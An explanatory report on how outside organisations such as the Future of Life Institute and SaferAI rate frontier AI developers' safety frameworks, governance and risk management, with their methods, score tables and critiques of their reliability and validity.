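# Independent ratings of frontier AI developers' governance and risk management

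## What the ratings measure and who produces them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several outside organizations rate these companies using letter grades or percentage scores. The raters assess the company more than any one of its products, looking at how well it governs itself and how it manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here usually means help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, or the loss of human control over an AI system.

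The best-known ratings are the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition; the risk-management ratings of SaferAI, a French nonprofit; and AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. None of these raters has the power to inspect a company or demand its records, so what they can grade depends largely on what companies put in writing.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

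A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company first tried it that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to write and publish such policies. Four more signed later.

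METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. That is well below the twenty that had signed the Seoul commitments. A few companies already had policies of this kind before Seoul, but the commitments gave outsiders a public promise to hold the others to.

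The core of a framework is a set of conditional commitments. The company first names the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, most often by helping someone build a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or speeding up AI research. For each of these it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, placed one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each company then tests its models at stated times. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must secure it more tightly against theft and put stronger safeguards on its use, such as filters that block dangerous requests. If those protections are not ready, the company stops deployment or further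 development until they are.

Not every framework contains all of this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records safeguards on use in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven companies stated that their tests would try to bring out a model's full capabilities. Weaker tests can make a dangerous model look harmless, which makes a threshold much less useful. The documents also differ in purpose. Cohere and NVIDIA devote much of theirs to risks in particular areas of use, such as unlawful discrimination, so criteria designed for catastrophic risk will suit them less well than they suit Anthropic.

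*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind SaferAI's ratings, says a company should set thresholds and also justify why its measures keep risk at an acceptable level. Its criteria cover how the company finds, analyses and treats risks, and who inside the company makes decisions and who checks them. The criteria for risk analysis include a stated risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability and severity of harm the company says it will accept. The paper argues that a company that never states its tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't dispute it or notice when it loosens.

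Frameworks have since gained some legal weight. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Companies also revise these documents often. The Future of Life Institute observed in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all been publishing or updating fuller versions as European and American deadlines approached. A framework's score therefore applies to only one version and can go out of date within months.

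### What an outsider can see

A company's framework sets out what it intends to do. To learn what it has done, raters turn first to system cards, the reports that developers release alongside a model to describe its capabilities, its limitations and the tests they ran on it. Raters also use research papers, blog posts and testimony to legislatures. The company itself produces all of this material and does most of the testing behind it. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of the checking of models still took place within the firms that build them.

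Some information about a company's practices is not public, so raters can only get it by asking the company. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a 35-question survey on matters such as whistleblower protection, external testing before release, and the use of new models inside the company. In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. A company that does not reply may have poor practices, or it may have decent ones that it chose not to disclose. The institute acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily distinguish poor transparency from poor management.

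Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for models, need less cooperation from developers because anyone with access to a model can run them. Stanford University's HELM Safety suite is one example. Outside testing matters more because developers rarely publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks with their frontier models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Benchmarks are weak evidence about a company because they measure only the model. A model may refuse every harmful request in the test set, but the results would not show whether anyone at the company had the authority to stop its release. Benchmarks are also limited as evidence about models. Kumari cites an Anthropic paper which warned that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use.

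Raters also draw on press reports, court filings and the occasional leak or whistleblower. These sources are more valuable than their number suggests because they can contradict the official documents. The Future of Life Institute, for example, considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars a person from criticising the firm. It also credits investigative journalists with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. Coverage is uneven, however, so a company that reporters follow closely will probably have a longer list of known failings than an obscure one that behaves no better.

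Much remains hidden from raters whatever method they use. The clearest example is how developers protect model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards, so most other precautions depend on keeping them secure. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey address weight security, so the intention is public, but companies rarely disclose what they spend on it or how their defences work. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess this security and looks instead at how companies evaluate the cybersecurity risks of their models. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a forum post, complained that one developer's plan for stronger security had too little detail to be much better than a request for trust.

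Safety culture is similarly hard to observe. Raters also generally cannot check the specific claims a company makes. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume that official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation. Even if better evidence is produced, the raters may not see it. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed, provides for an external party to assess each company's safety practices. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the assessor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The summary mentions no duty to publish them.

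### The raters

Four ratings recur in the literature. The table lists the type of organisation that produces each one rather than its budget, because information on what the ratings cost and who funds them is not readily available.

| Rating | Who produces it | Editions | Companies | What it rates | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that takes donations | First in November 2024, latest in July 2026 | Nine | Company practice in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing | Letter grades, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) |
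| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France | First in October 2024, latest update in July 2026 | Twelve in the 2025 paper | Published safety frameworks | 0% to 100% |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher | Latest update on 15 September 2025 | Leading AI companies | What companies do to avert catastrophic risks | Score from a checklist |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A research centre at Stanford University | First in October 2023, second in May 2024 | Developers of large general-purpose models | What developers disclose about their models | Score from a checklist |

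The rating scales and the number of companies covered have changed. SaferAI originally scored companies out of five, according to its post *Towards quantitative AI risk management*. By July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described the current percentage scale, on which 0% means that a framework does not mention a practice at all. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began with six companies. Its summer 2025 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered seven, and the winter 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025) announced on 2 December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, covered eight. A Winter 2026 edition would have been due around the same date a year later, but on 2 December 2026 FLI's website still showed the Summer 2026 edition as current.

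The two larger ratings, FLI's of nine companies and SaferAI's of twelve, have only five companies in common: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. FLI also grades Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, and urges all four to publish a full safety framework. SaferAI rates the frameworks themselves, so its results leave out companies that have never written one. FLI grades companies with or without a framework and can mark them down for lacking one.

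The ratings also share some material. FLI uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks part of its index, and AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research for another part, though FLI's own reviewers do all the grading. When two of these ratings agree, it may be partly because they drew on the same material.

Raters can also be independent of the companies without being neutral. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also engages in policy advocacy and makes grants. SaferAI aims to make frontier AI safer through better risk management and to make private developers more accountable, according to its statement of purpose, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* Neither position is improper, but both organisations publish their ratings partly to change how companies behave, and a rating that suits that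 purpose may differ from one a regulator would design.

These ratings are easy to confuse with two related kinds of work, descriptions of companies' frameworks and tests of their models. METR, for example, describes frameworks without scoring them. An early scoring exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI safety policies*, is closer to the present ratings because it gave percentage marks to the policies that companies had written in answer to a government request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a "Safety Index" on 1 December 2026 that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Despite its name, the index does not assess how a company runs itself. Conversely, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that FLI's scores do not certify how safely any particular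 model performs.

### Reliability, validity and compensatory scoring

Each rating is made up of criteria, which are individually scored items. FLI calls its 37 criteria "indicators" and groups them into "domains". A criterion's weight is its share of the total score. Judging whether the totals are meaningful requires three more terms, all from the study of testing.

Reliability is how closely different raters, or the same rater on two occasions, agree when scoring the same evidence. Suppose two teachers mark the same essay and one gives it 75 while the other gives it 50. The pupil's mark then depends heavily on who marked the essay, and a parent can learn very little from a ten-point difference between two pupils.

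A score is valid if it tracks what it claims to measure, which here is how well a company manages risk. The written part of a driving test is highly reliable, since any two markers with the answer key will reach the same total, but it is a poor measure of whether someone can merge onto a motorway in the rain. Ratings of published policies face a similar difficulty because a documented commitment may not reflect what the company does, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method.

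FLI averages its grades and SaferAI adds up weighted scores. Both methods are compensatory, meaning that a high mark on one item makes up for a low mark on another. A practical driving test is not compensatory, because a candidate who runs a red light fails however well they park. Under FLI's and SaferAI's methods, a company with a serious gap in one area can still score higher than a company that is mediocre throughout.

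The red-light rule matters most for yes-or-no decisions, such as fitness decisions. A fitness decision, also called a fit-and-proper test, is an authority's ruling on whether an applicant has the integrity, competence and organisation to hold a licence. If governments came to license frontier developers, they would need evidence on those points, and the ratings already provide some in a comparable form. Stelling and colleagues name regulators among the intended users of such assessments, and an authority with few AI specialists would have an obvious reason to use them.

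## Scoring published safety policies: SaferAI's risk-management ratings

SaferAI compares each company's safety framework with a long list of practices borrowed from other dangerous industries, gives a percentage mark for each practice, and combines the marks into a total. It publishes the marks, the weights and its reasons, so an outsider can retrace most of the arithmetic. The totals are low. Anthropic scores highest of the twelve companies, at 34%.

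### The benchmark

The list of practices comes from *A frontier AI risk management framework* by Campos and colleagues (2025), which adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray helped write this framework and also helped rate companies against it in the paper by Stelling and colleagues.

SaferAI's benchmark has four dimensions. Risk identification includes searching for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it would know that a model had exceeded that level. Risk treatment covers safeguards and checks that they keep working. Risk governance covers decision-making, challenges to decisions, and audits.

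Risk analysis relies on two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how much danger a model poses, usually its result on a capability test. A key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work. Campos and colleagues want companies to join the two in an if-then rule. For example, a company might say that if a model can guide someone with basic technical training through making a biological weapon, then attempts to trick the model into doing so must succeed less than 1% of the time. The rule sets a threshold for the key risk indicator and the threshold that the key control indicator must then meet. A company that can't get below 1% should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

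The company should also justify the figure of 1%. That requires risk modelling, a step-by-step analysis of how a model's abilities could lead to harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. The analysis should show that the risk remaining after safeguards is within the company's risk tolerance. No company has published a rule that meets this standard. Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 10% for setting numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse.

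### From a single mark to a total

The four dimensions contain 65 criteria: 9 on risk identification, 15 on risk analysis, 21 on risk treatment and 20 on governance. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, however many criteria it has. Every criterion has a checklist of things to look for in the framework, and the scorer chooses one of seven marks.

| Mark | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the practice |
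| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including difficult cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

Companies' scores for how often they test their models range from 0% to 100%. Anthropic gets 100% because it ties testing to both fixed time intervals and increases in the computing power used for training. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gets 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Microsoft gets 75% for promising to test at least every six months. OpenAI gets 0%, although it gets 90% on a separate criterion for how thoroughly it tries to bring out a model's abilities.

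Companies also score higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider", because Stelling and colleagues think a framework should let outsiders predict, before a danger appears, what the company will do. But they apply this rule unevenly. xAI promises only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are too high, which they call heavily hedged. xAI still gets 50% for its policy on halting development, the same mark as OpenAI, which commits to halting further development at its highest capability threshold.

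One researcher assigns the initial scores for risk identification, analysis and treatment, and a second assigns those for governance. Two more then review every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. Rating twelve companies on 65 criteria produces 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

A sheet from the July 2025 edition, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, makes it possible to follow one score through the weights. Anthropic received 50% for how well its policy covered the main known risks and 10% for explaining why it had left others out. These two criteria have equal weight, so Anthropic's score for known risks was 30%. Known risks count for 40% of risk identification. The search for unknown risks counts for 20%, and there Anthropic scored 0%. Risk modelling counts for the other 40%, and Anthropic scored 41%.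 The calculation is therefore:

(0.40 × 30%) + (0.20 × 0%) + (0.40 × 41%) = 28.4%

SaferAI rounds this to 28%. Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total, so it contributed about seven of the 35 percentage points Anthropic received overall in that edition.

The same multiplication gives each practice's share of the total score. Under the paper's weights, coverage of known risks counts for 5%, a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short for just over 3%, and having an executive risk officer for less than 1%. A company with no halting policy would lose about three points out of 100, and could recover them by covering more of the known risks. This compensatory scoring lets a company make up for lacking what many people would consider the most important promise in a framework.

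In a few places SaferAI takes the higher of two scores instead of averaging them. For example, a company can earn credit for its security measures either by defining them precisely and giving evidence that they are sufficient, or by having outsiders verify them. Stelling and colleagues allow this because both routes can achieve the same objective.

### Editions and scope

Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that xAI did worst in the first ratings, released in October 2024, and that SaferAI's founder, Campos, wanted to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk. That edition used a five-point scale on which anything above four counted as "strong", and SaferAI wrote in *Towards quantitative AI risk management* that every company was still far from that level.

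The first edition used all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers. In July 2025 SaferAI switched to frameworks alone, and Stelling and colleagues give several reasons. A framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers search a model for dangers that nobody has specified in advance. Its framework doesn't mention the practice, so outsiders can't tell whether the company still does this. Large companies also publish more than small ones, and the detail in system cards varies even between models from the same company.

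The narrower scope makes comparisons between companies fairer, but it penalises a company that does good work and promises little. It also means that the newer scores can't be compared directly with the older ones. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI moved past Google DeepMind into second place. The lower scores are weak evidence that either company had become worse at managing risk, because SaferAI changed both the scale and the evidence it used between the two ratings.

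The July 2025 totals were 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. The paper extended the ratings to twelve companies and took account of new frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind. The scores from the July 2026 update of SaferAI's website remain unconfirmed, so the results below come from the paper and may be out of date.

SaferAI based Anthropic's score on version 2.2 of the company's policy, dated May 2025, which has since been replaced. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists version 3.0 in February 2026, a rewrite that dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and four more versions by July.

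### Results for the twelve companies

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
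| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic and OpenAI score well above the rest, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. Meta scores slightly above Google DeepMind, but other raters place Google DeepMind above Meta.

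Risk tolerance is one of the weakest areas. A complete statement would combine a severity with a probability, such as a less than 1% chance each year of more than $500 million in damage. Stelling and colleagues found no company that does this. Several describe the outcomes they want to avoid but give no probability. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk, and xAI names a figure of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Without a probability, these figures aren't enough to judge whether a particular release is acceptable. xAI's wording, for example, doesn't distinguish a one-in-ten chance of a hundred deaths from a one-in-a-million chance. Meta has the highest score for setting a tolerance, at 22%.

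Governance scores are low for a different reason, since other industries have long had the positions and committees that SaferAI looks for. Only Anthropic has a role that closely resembles an executive risk officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and oversees the policy, which earns 75%. Stelling and colleagues withhold the rest partly because they can't tell whether the officer makes the decisions or challenges them. They think a company needs to separate the people who assess risk from those who decide on releases, so that commercial pressure doesn't override safety. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each get 25% for a similar role, and the other eight companies get 0%.

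Internal audit is almost as rare. Seven companies score 0%, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scores highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit. It is unclear whether those auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed procedure. External review is somewhat more common. G42 promises annual external audits, and Anthropic promises an external review roughly once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures.

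Companies also say little about dangers outside the standard categories. Nine of the twelve score 0% for looking for unknown risks before release, and the other three score at most 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control is 6%. Stelling and colleagues accept that this low score may reflect honest uncertainty, since nobody yet knows which measures would work. All twelve companies score 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Uncertainty is a weaker excuse here, because making that commitment requires no new science.

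Some practices are much better established. Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Amazon scores 74% on security measures, helped by nearly three pages of detail, including specific encryption standards.

Because xAI and Google DeepMind replaced their frameworks during the assessment, Stelling and colleagues could also track changes in wording. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that would oversee it, while the new one refers instead to an unspecified "appropriate governance function". Both companies lost marks. A company can simplify a document while keeping or even improving the process behind it, so neither change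 proves that practice got worse. Neither company explained its changes clearly enough for outsiders to tell whether it had.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI calculates the peer ceiling by taking the highest score that any company received on each criterion and applying the usual weights. The result is the score a company would get if it copied the best available practice on each criterion. Its governance would combine Anthropic's risk officer, G42's management risk committee and OpenAI's board committee on safety.

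The current version of the paper gives the ceiling as 54% in the abstract, the conclusion and the full results, but as 51% in a summary table. The figures differ because the summary table uses 28% as the ceiling for risk analysis, which is OpenAI's total and the highest of any single company. The full results use 39%, calculated from the best marks on each criterion. The four ceilings of 47%, 39%, 54% and 75% average 54%, so that is the correct figure.

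The ceiling of 54% is three times the median, which weakens the argument that companies score badly only because SaferAI asks for the impossible. For most of the points a company misses below that ceiling, at least one other company has already published something better. Stelling and colleagues use the differences between dimensions to suggest what is holding companies back. The ceiling for governance is 75% and the median is 20%, so good examples exist but most companies haven't adopted them. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, possibly because nobody has worked out how to do it properly.

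The imaginary company may still be harder to build than its 54% score suggests. On sixteen of the 65 criteria, the highest mark belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities. Those companies may have found better practices, but they may also find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them. Also, if the scorers are sometimes a little generous and sometimes a little harsh, choosing the highest of twelve marks will tend to pick out the generous ones. The true ceiling is therefore probably somewhat below 54%, though still far above the median.

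### Objections and replies

SaferAI mostly scores whether a commitment exists and has little ability to judge its quality. A company can earn a high mark for defining capability thresholds but set them so high that a dangerous model doesn't reach them. It can also promise an external audit and hire an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to find anything wrong. Stelling and colleagues give both examples and say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how safeguards perform. That is reasonable, but it fits poorly with their own scale, whose upper marks describe implementation as "thorough" or "mature". A framework can show that a company has thought carefully about a safeguard, but not that the safeguard is in place.

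It also cannot show that the company will keep its word. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share test results. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly anyway. On this view, a company with excellent private procedures and a vague framework deserves its low mark, because the vagueness prevents anyone from holding it to account. This argument is persuasive if the score measures accountability, but much less so if a reader takes 20% to mean that the company manages risk badly.

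Critics can also object that the benchmark is far more demanding than current practice, as SaferAI intends it to be. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, but argue that regulators, investors and the public may want the same assurance from AI companies that they get from other high-risk industries. The choice of criteria has a large effect on the scores. When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 practices from a British government document, the best company met 82% of them. The difference between that figure and SaferAI's 34% is not evidence that safety policies got worse between the two assessments. SaferAI's percentages are useful mainly for comparison with each other and with the peer ceiling, and the scale has no obvious threshold at which a framework becomes good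 enough.

A more basic problem is that the marks depend on judgement. There is no sharp boundary between "partly addressed", which scores 25%, and "a structured approach with important gaps", which scores 50%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that several researchers reviewed the scores and discussed them until disagreements were minimal, and that readers can check the published reasoning. Discussion improves the scores, but the final scores don't show how far the researchers disagreed at the start. Readers would need to know that to judge reliability, and the account of the method gives no figure for it.

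Anthropic's two sets of results provide a rough check on the consistency of the scoring. Version 2.2 of its policy was in force from May 2025 until February 2026, so the July 2025 sheet and the paper probably assess the same text. They share seven risk-identification criteria, and Anthropic's marks differ on five. Its marks for publishing risk models and for a precise modelling method both fell from 50% to 25%. Its mark for outside validation of those models rose from 25% to 50%, and its mark for explaining excluded risks rose from 10% to 25%. These changes largely cancelled out, so the score for the whole dimension fell only from 28% to 26%. SaferAI reorganised some criteria between the two editions and may have adjusted marks for consistency with newly added companies, so scorer error need not explain all the differences. Even so, the totals look steadier than the individual marks, and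 Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is too small to mean much.

SaferAI had a conflict of interest in rating G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates. It helped write G42's framework, then ranked the company third, above Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection in footnotes to the method and the results, and they publish their reasoning, so readers can check G42's marks as they can any other company's. In describing the scoring process, they mention no separate arrangement for G42, such as an outside scorer.

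Even a perfectly fair scorer would probably give G42 good marks, because people familiar with the criteria had helped to draft the document. Any company that follows SaferAI's suggestions, as SaferAI wants, could similarly raise its score whether or not its conduct changed. The conflict matters little for the overall findings. Removing G42 would leave the median at 18% and lower the peer ceiling only to about 52%. The ceiling would drop mostly because no other company has a comparable management risk committee. The conflict largely affects only G42's own position, which warrants more caution than the rest.

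### An alternative with fewer grades

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a simpler approach in *A grading rubric for AI safety frameworks* (2024). Their rubric has seven broad criteria, such as robustness, each graded from A to F, but they did not use it to grade any company. Stelling and colleagues argue that such broad criteria describe the qualities a framework should have but not the practices that would achieve them. A company that received a D for robustness might not know what to change, whereas SaferAI can point to a missing audit or an undefined threshold.

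The broader rubric has an advantage where SaferAI's is weakest, because a grader who asks whether a framework is robust has to consider whether its parts would work together. That grader could give a poor grade to a document that mentions every recommended practice but sets its thresholds too high. This judgement requires more expertise and is harder for an outsider to check. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to do well on the broader rubrics too, but this can't be tested without a set of grades from the Alaga rubric.

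## Grades from an expert panel: the FLI AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives a panel of outside experts a file of evidence on each company and asks them for letter grades in six broad areas, whereas SaferAI's researchers score each company's published framework item by item. In FLI's Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

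### How the panel makes a grade

FLI's staff choose the companies and gather the evidence. For the Summer 2026 edition, they started from the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a public ranking of AI models. They also considered which companies were still investing in frontier models, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment.

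The staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents and answers from the five companies that returned FLI's survey. The 2026 survey also asked whether a company's outside testers had financial, governance or commercial ties to it, so that reviewers could judge the testers' independence.

Reviewers receive a grading sheet for each domain, with evidence on every company and a description of each letter grade. For governance, an A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels", a C means basic mechanisms with limited clarity or inconsistent use, and an F means no credible framework. The scale is absolute, so every company could pass or every company could fail.

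The sheets also summarise the rules that apply in different countries. American companies tend to publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies often work from draft laws and government standards. FLI says it isn't obvious which a company is more likely to follow, and it lets reviewers decide how much credit each deserves.

Seven reviewers assigned the grades in the 2026 edition. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China all do research on AI. Robert Trager of Oxford specialises in international governance, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also says the previous edition's reviewers were volunteers.

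Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well, giving each company one letter grade per domain. The instructions let reviewers decide how much each indicator matters, so one might base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure and another mostly on its treatment of whistleblowers.

FLI converts letter grades to points on the American grade scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with 0.3 added for a plus and subtracted for a minus. If three reviewers give a company B, C+ and C- for governance, those grades are worth 3.0, 2.3 and 1.7 points. They average 2.33, so the company gets a C+ for governance. The company's total is the average of its six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten.

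### What the six domains cover

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, monitoring of internal use, safety research |
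| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, lobbying |

In risk assessment, reviewers look at the tests a company has carried out, regardless of what it promises. They found documented testing at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model FLI assessed. Such a trial measures how much a model improves people's ability to do something dangerous. Outside testing also came late at OpenAI, which disclosed that it "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

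The current harms domain combines benchmark results with news of real incidents, and the two can support different grades. Reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud a C-, partly because its models did better on benchmarks than expected. They failed xAI, citing reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images, including of minors. FLI acknowledges that the domain probably understates present harm, because it has no good measure of effects such as lost independence of thought or damage to education.

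FLI uses SaferAI's criteria to assess safety frameworks, but its reviewers also give credit for things outside the framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but received a D- because reviewers recognised their dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no published framework, received an F. Some reviewers marked down even the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause development.

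Existential safety is the weakest domain. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three leading companies, yet gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Under FLI's scale, a company with no credible strategy should get an F. The three scored higher because of their research and their support for outside researchers. FLI counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba Cloud and none from the other four companies.

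A publication count measures effort better than progress, and at least one reviewer doubted that the main line of research would work. That research, called interpretability, tries to understand a model by examining its internal workings. The reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention", since finding a dangerous tendency inside a model doesn't remove it. The same research could therefore raise one reviewer's grade for a company but have little effect on another's.

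The highest grades were for information sharing. Anthropic was the only company that published both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its chatbot) and a detailed account of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI published only such an account, xAI published only some system prompts, and the other six companies published neither.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score | Overall |
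|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
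| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

A reader who tries to reproduce these scores from the letters will get the wrong answer. For Anthropic the calculation is:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

FLI's overall score for Anthropic is 2.66. This differs from the average of Anthropic's letter grades because FLI averages the exact domain scores, which it doesn't publish, and rounds down when it converts them to letters. A domain score of 2.95, for example, becomes a B-, which converts back to only 2.7. All 17 overall grades in the last two editions fit this rule. Anthropic's six letters alone are consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

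The letter grades also don't show how close some companies came to the next grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. FLI says OpenAI leads in risk assessment, but the three leading companies all have a C+ there, so readers can't check this without the exact scores.

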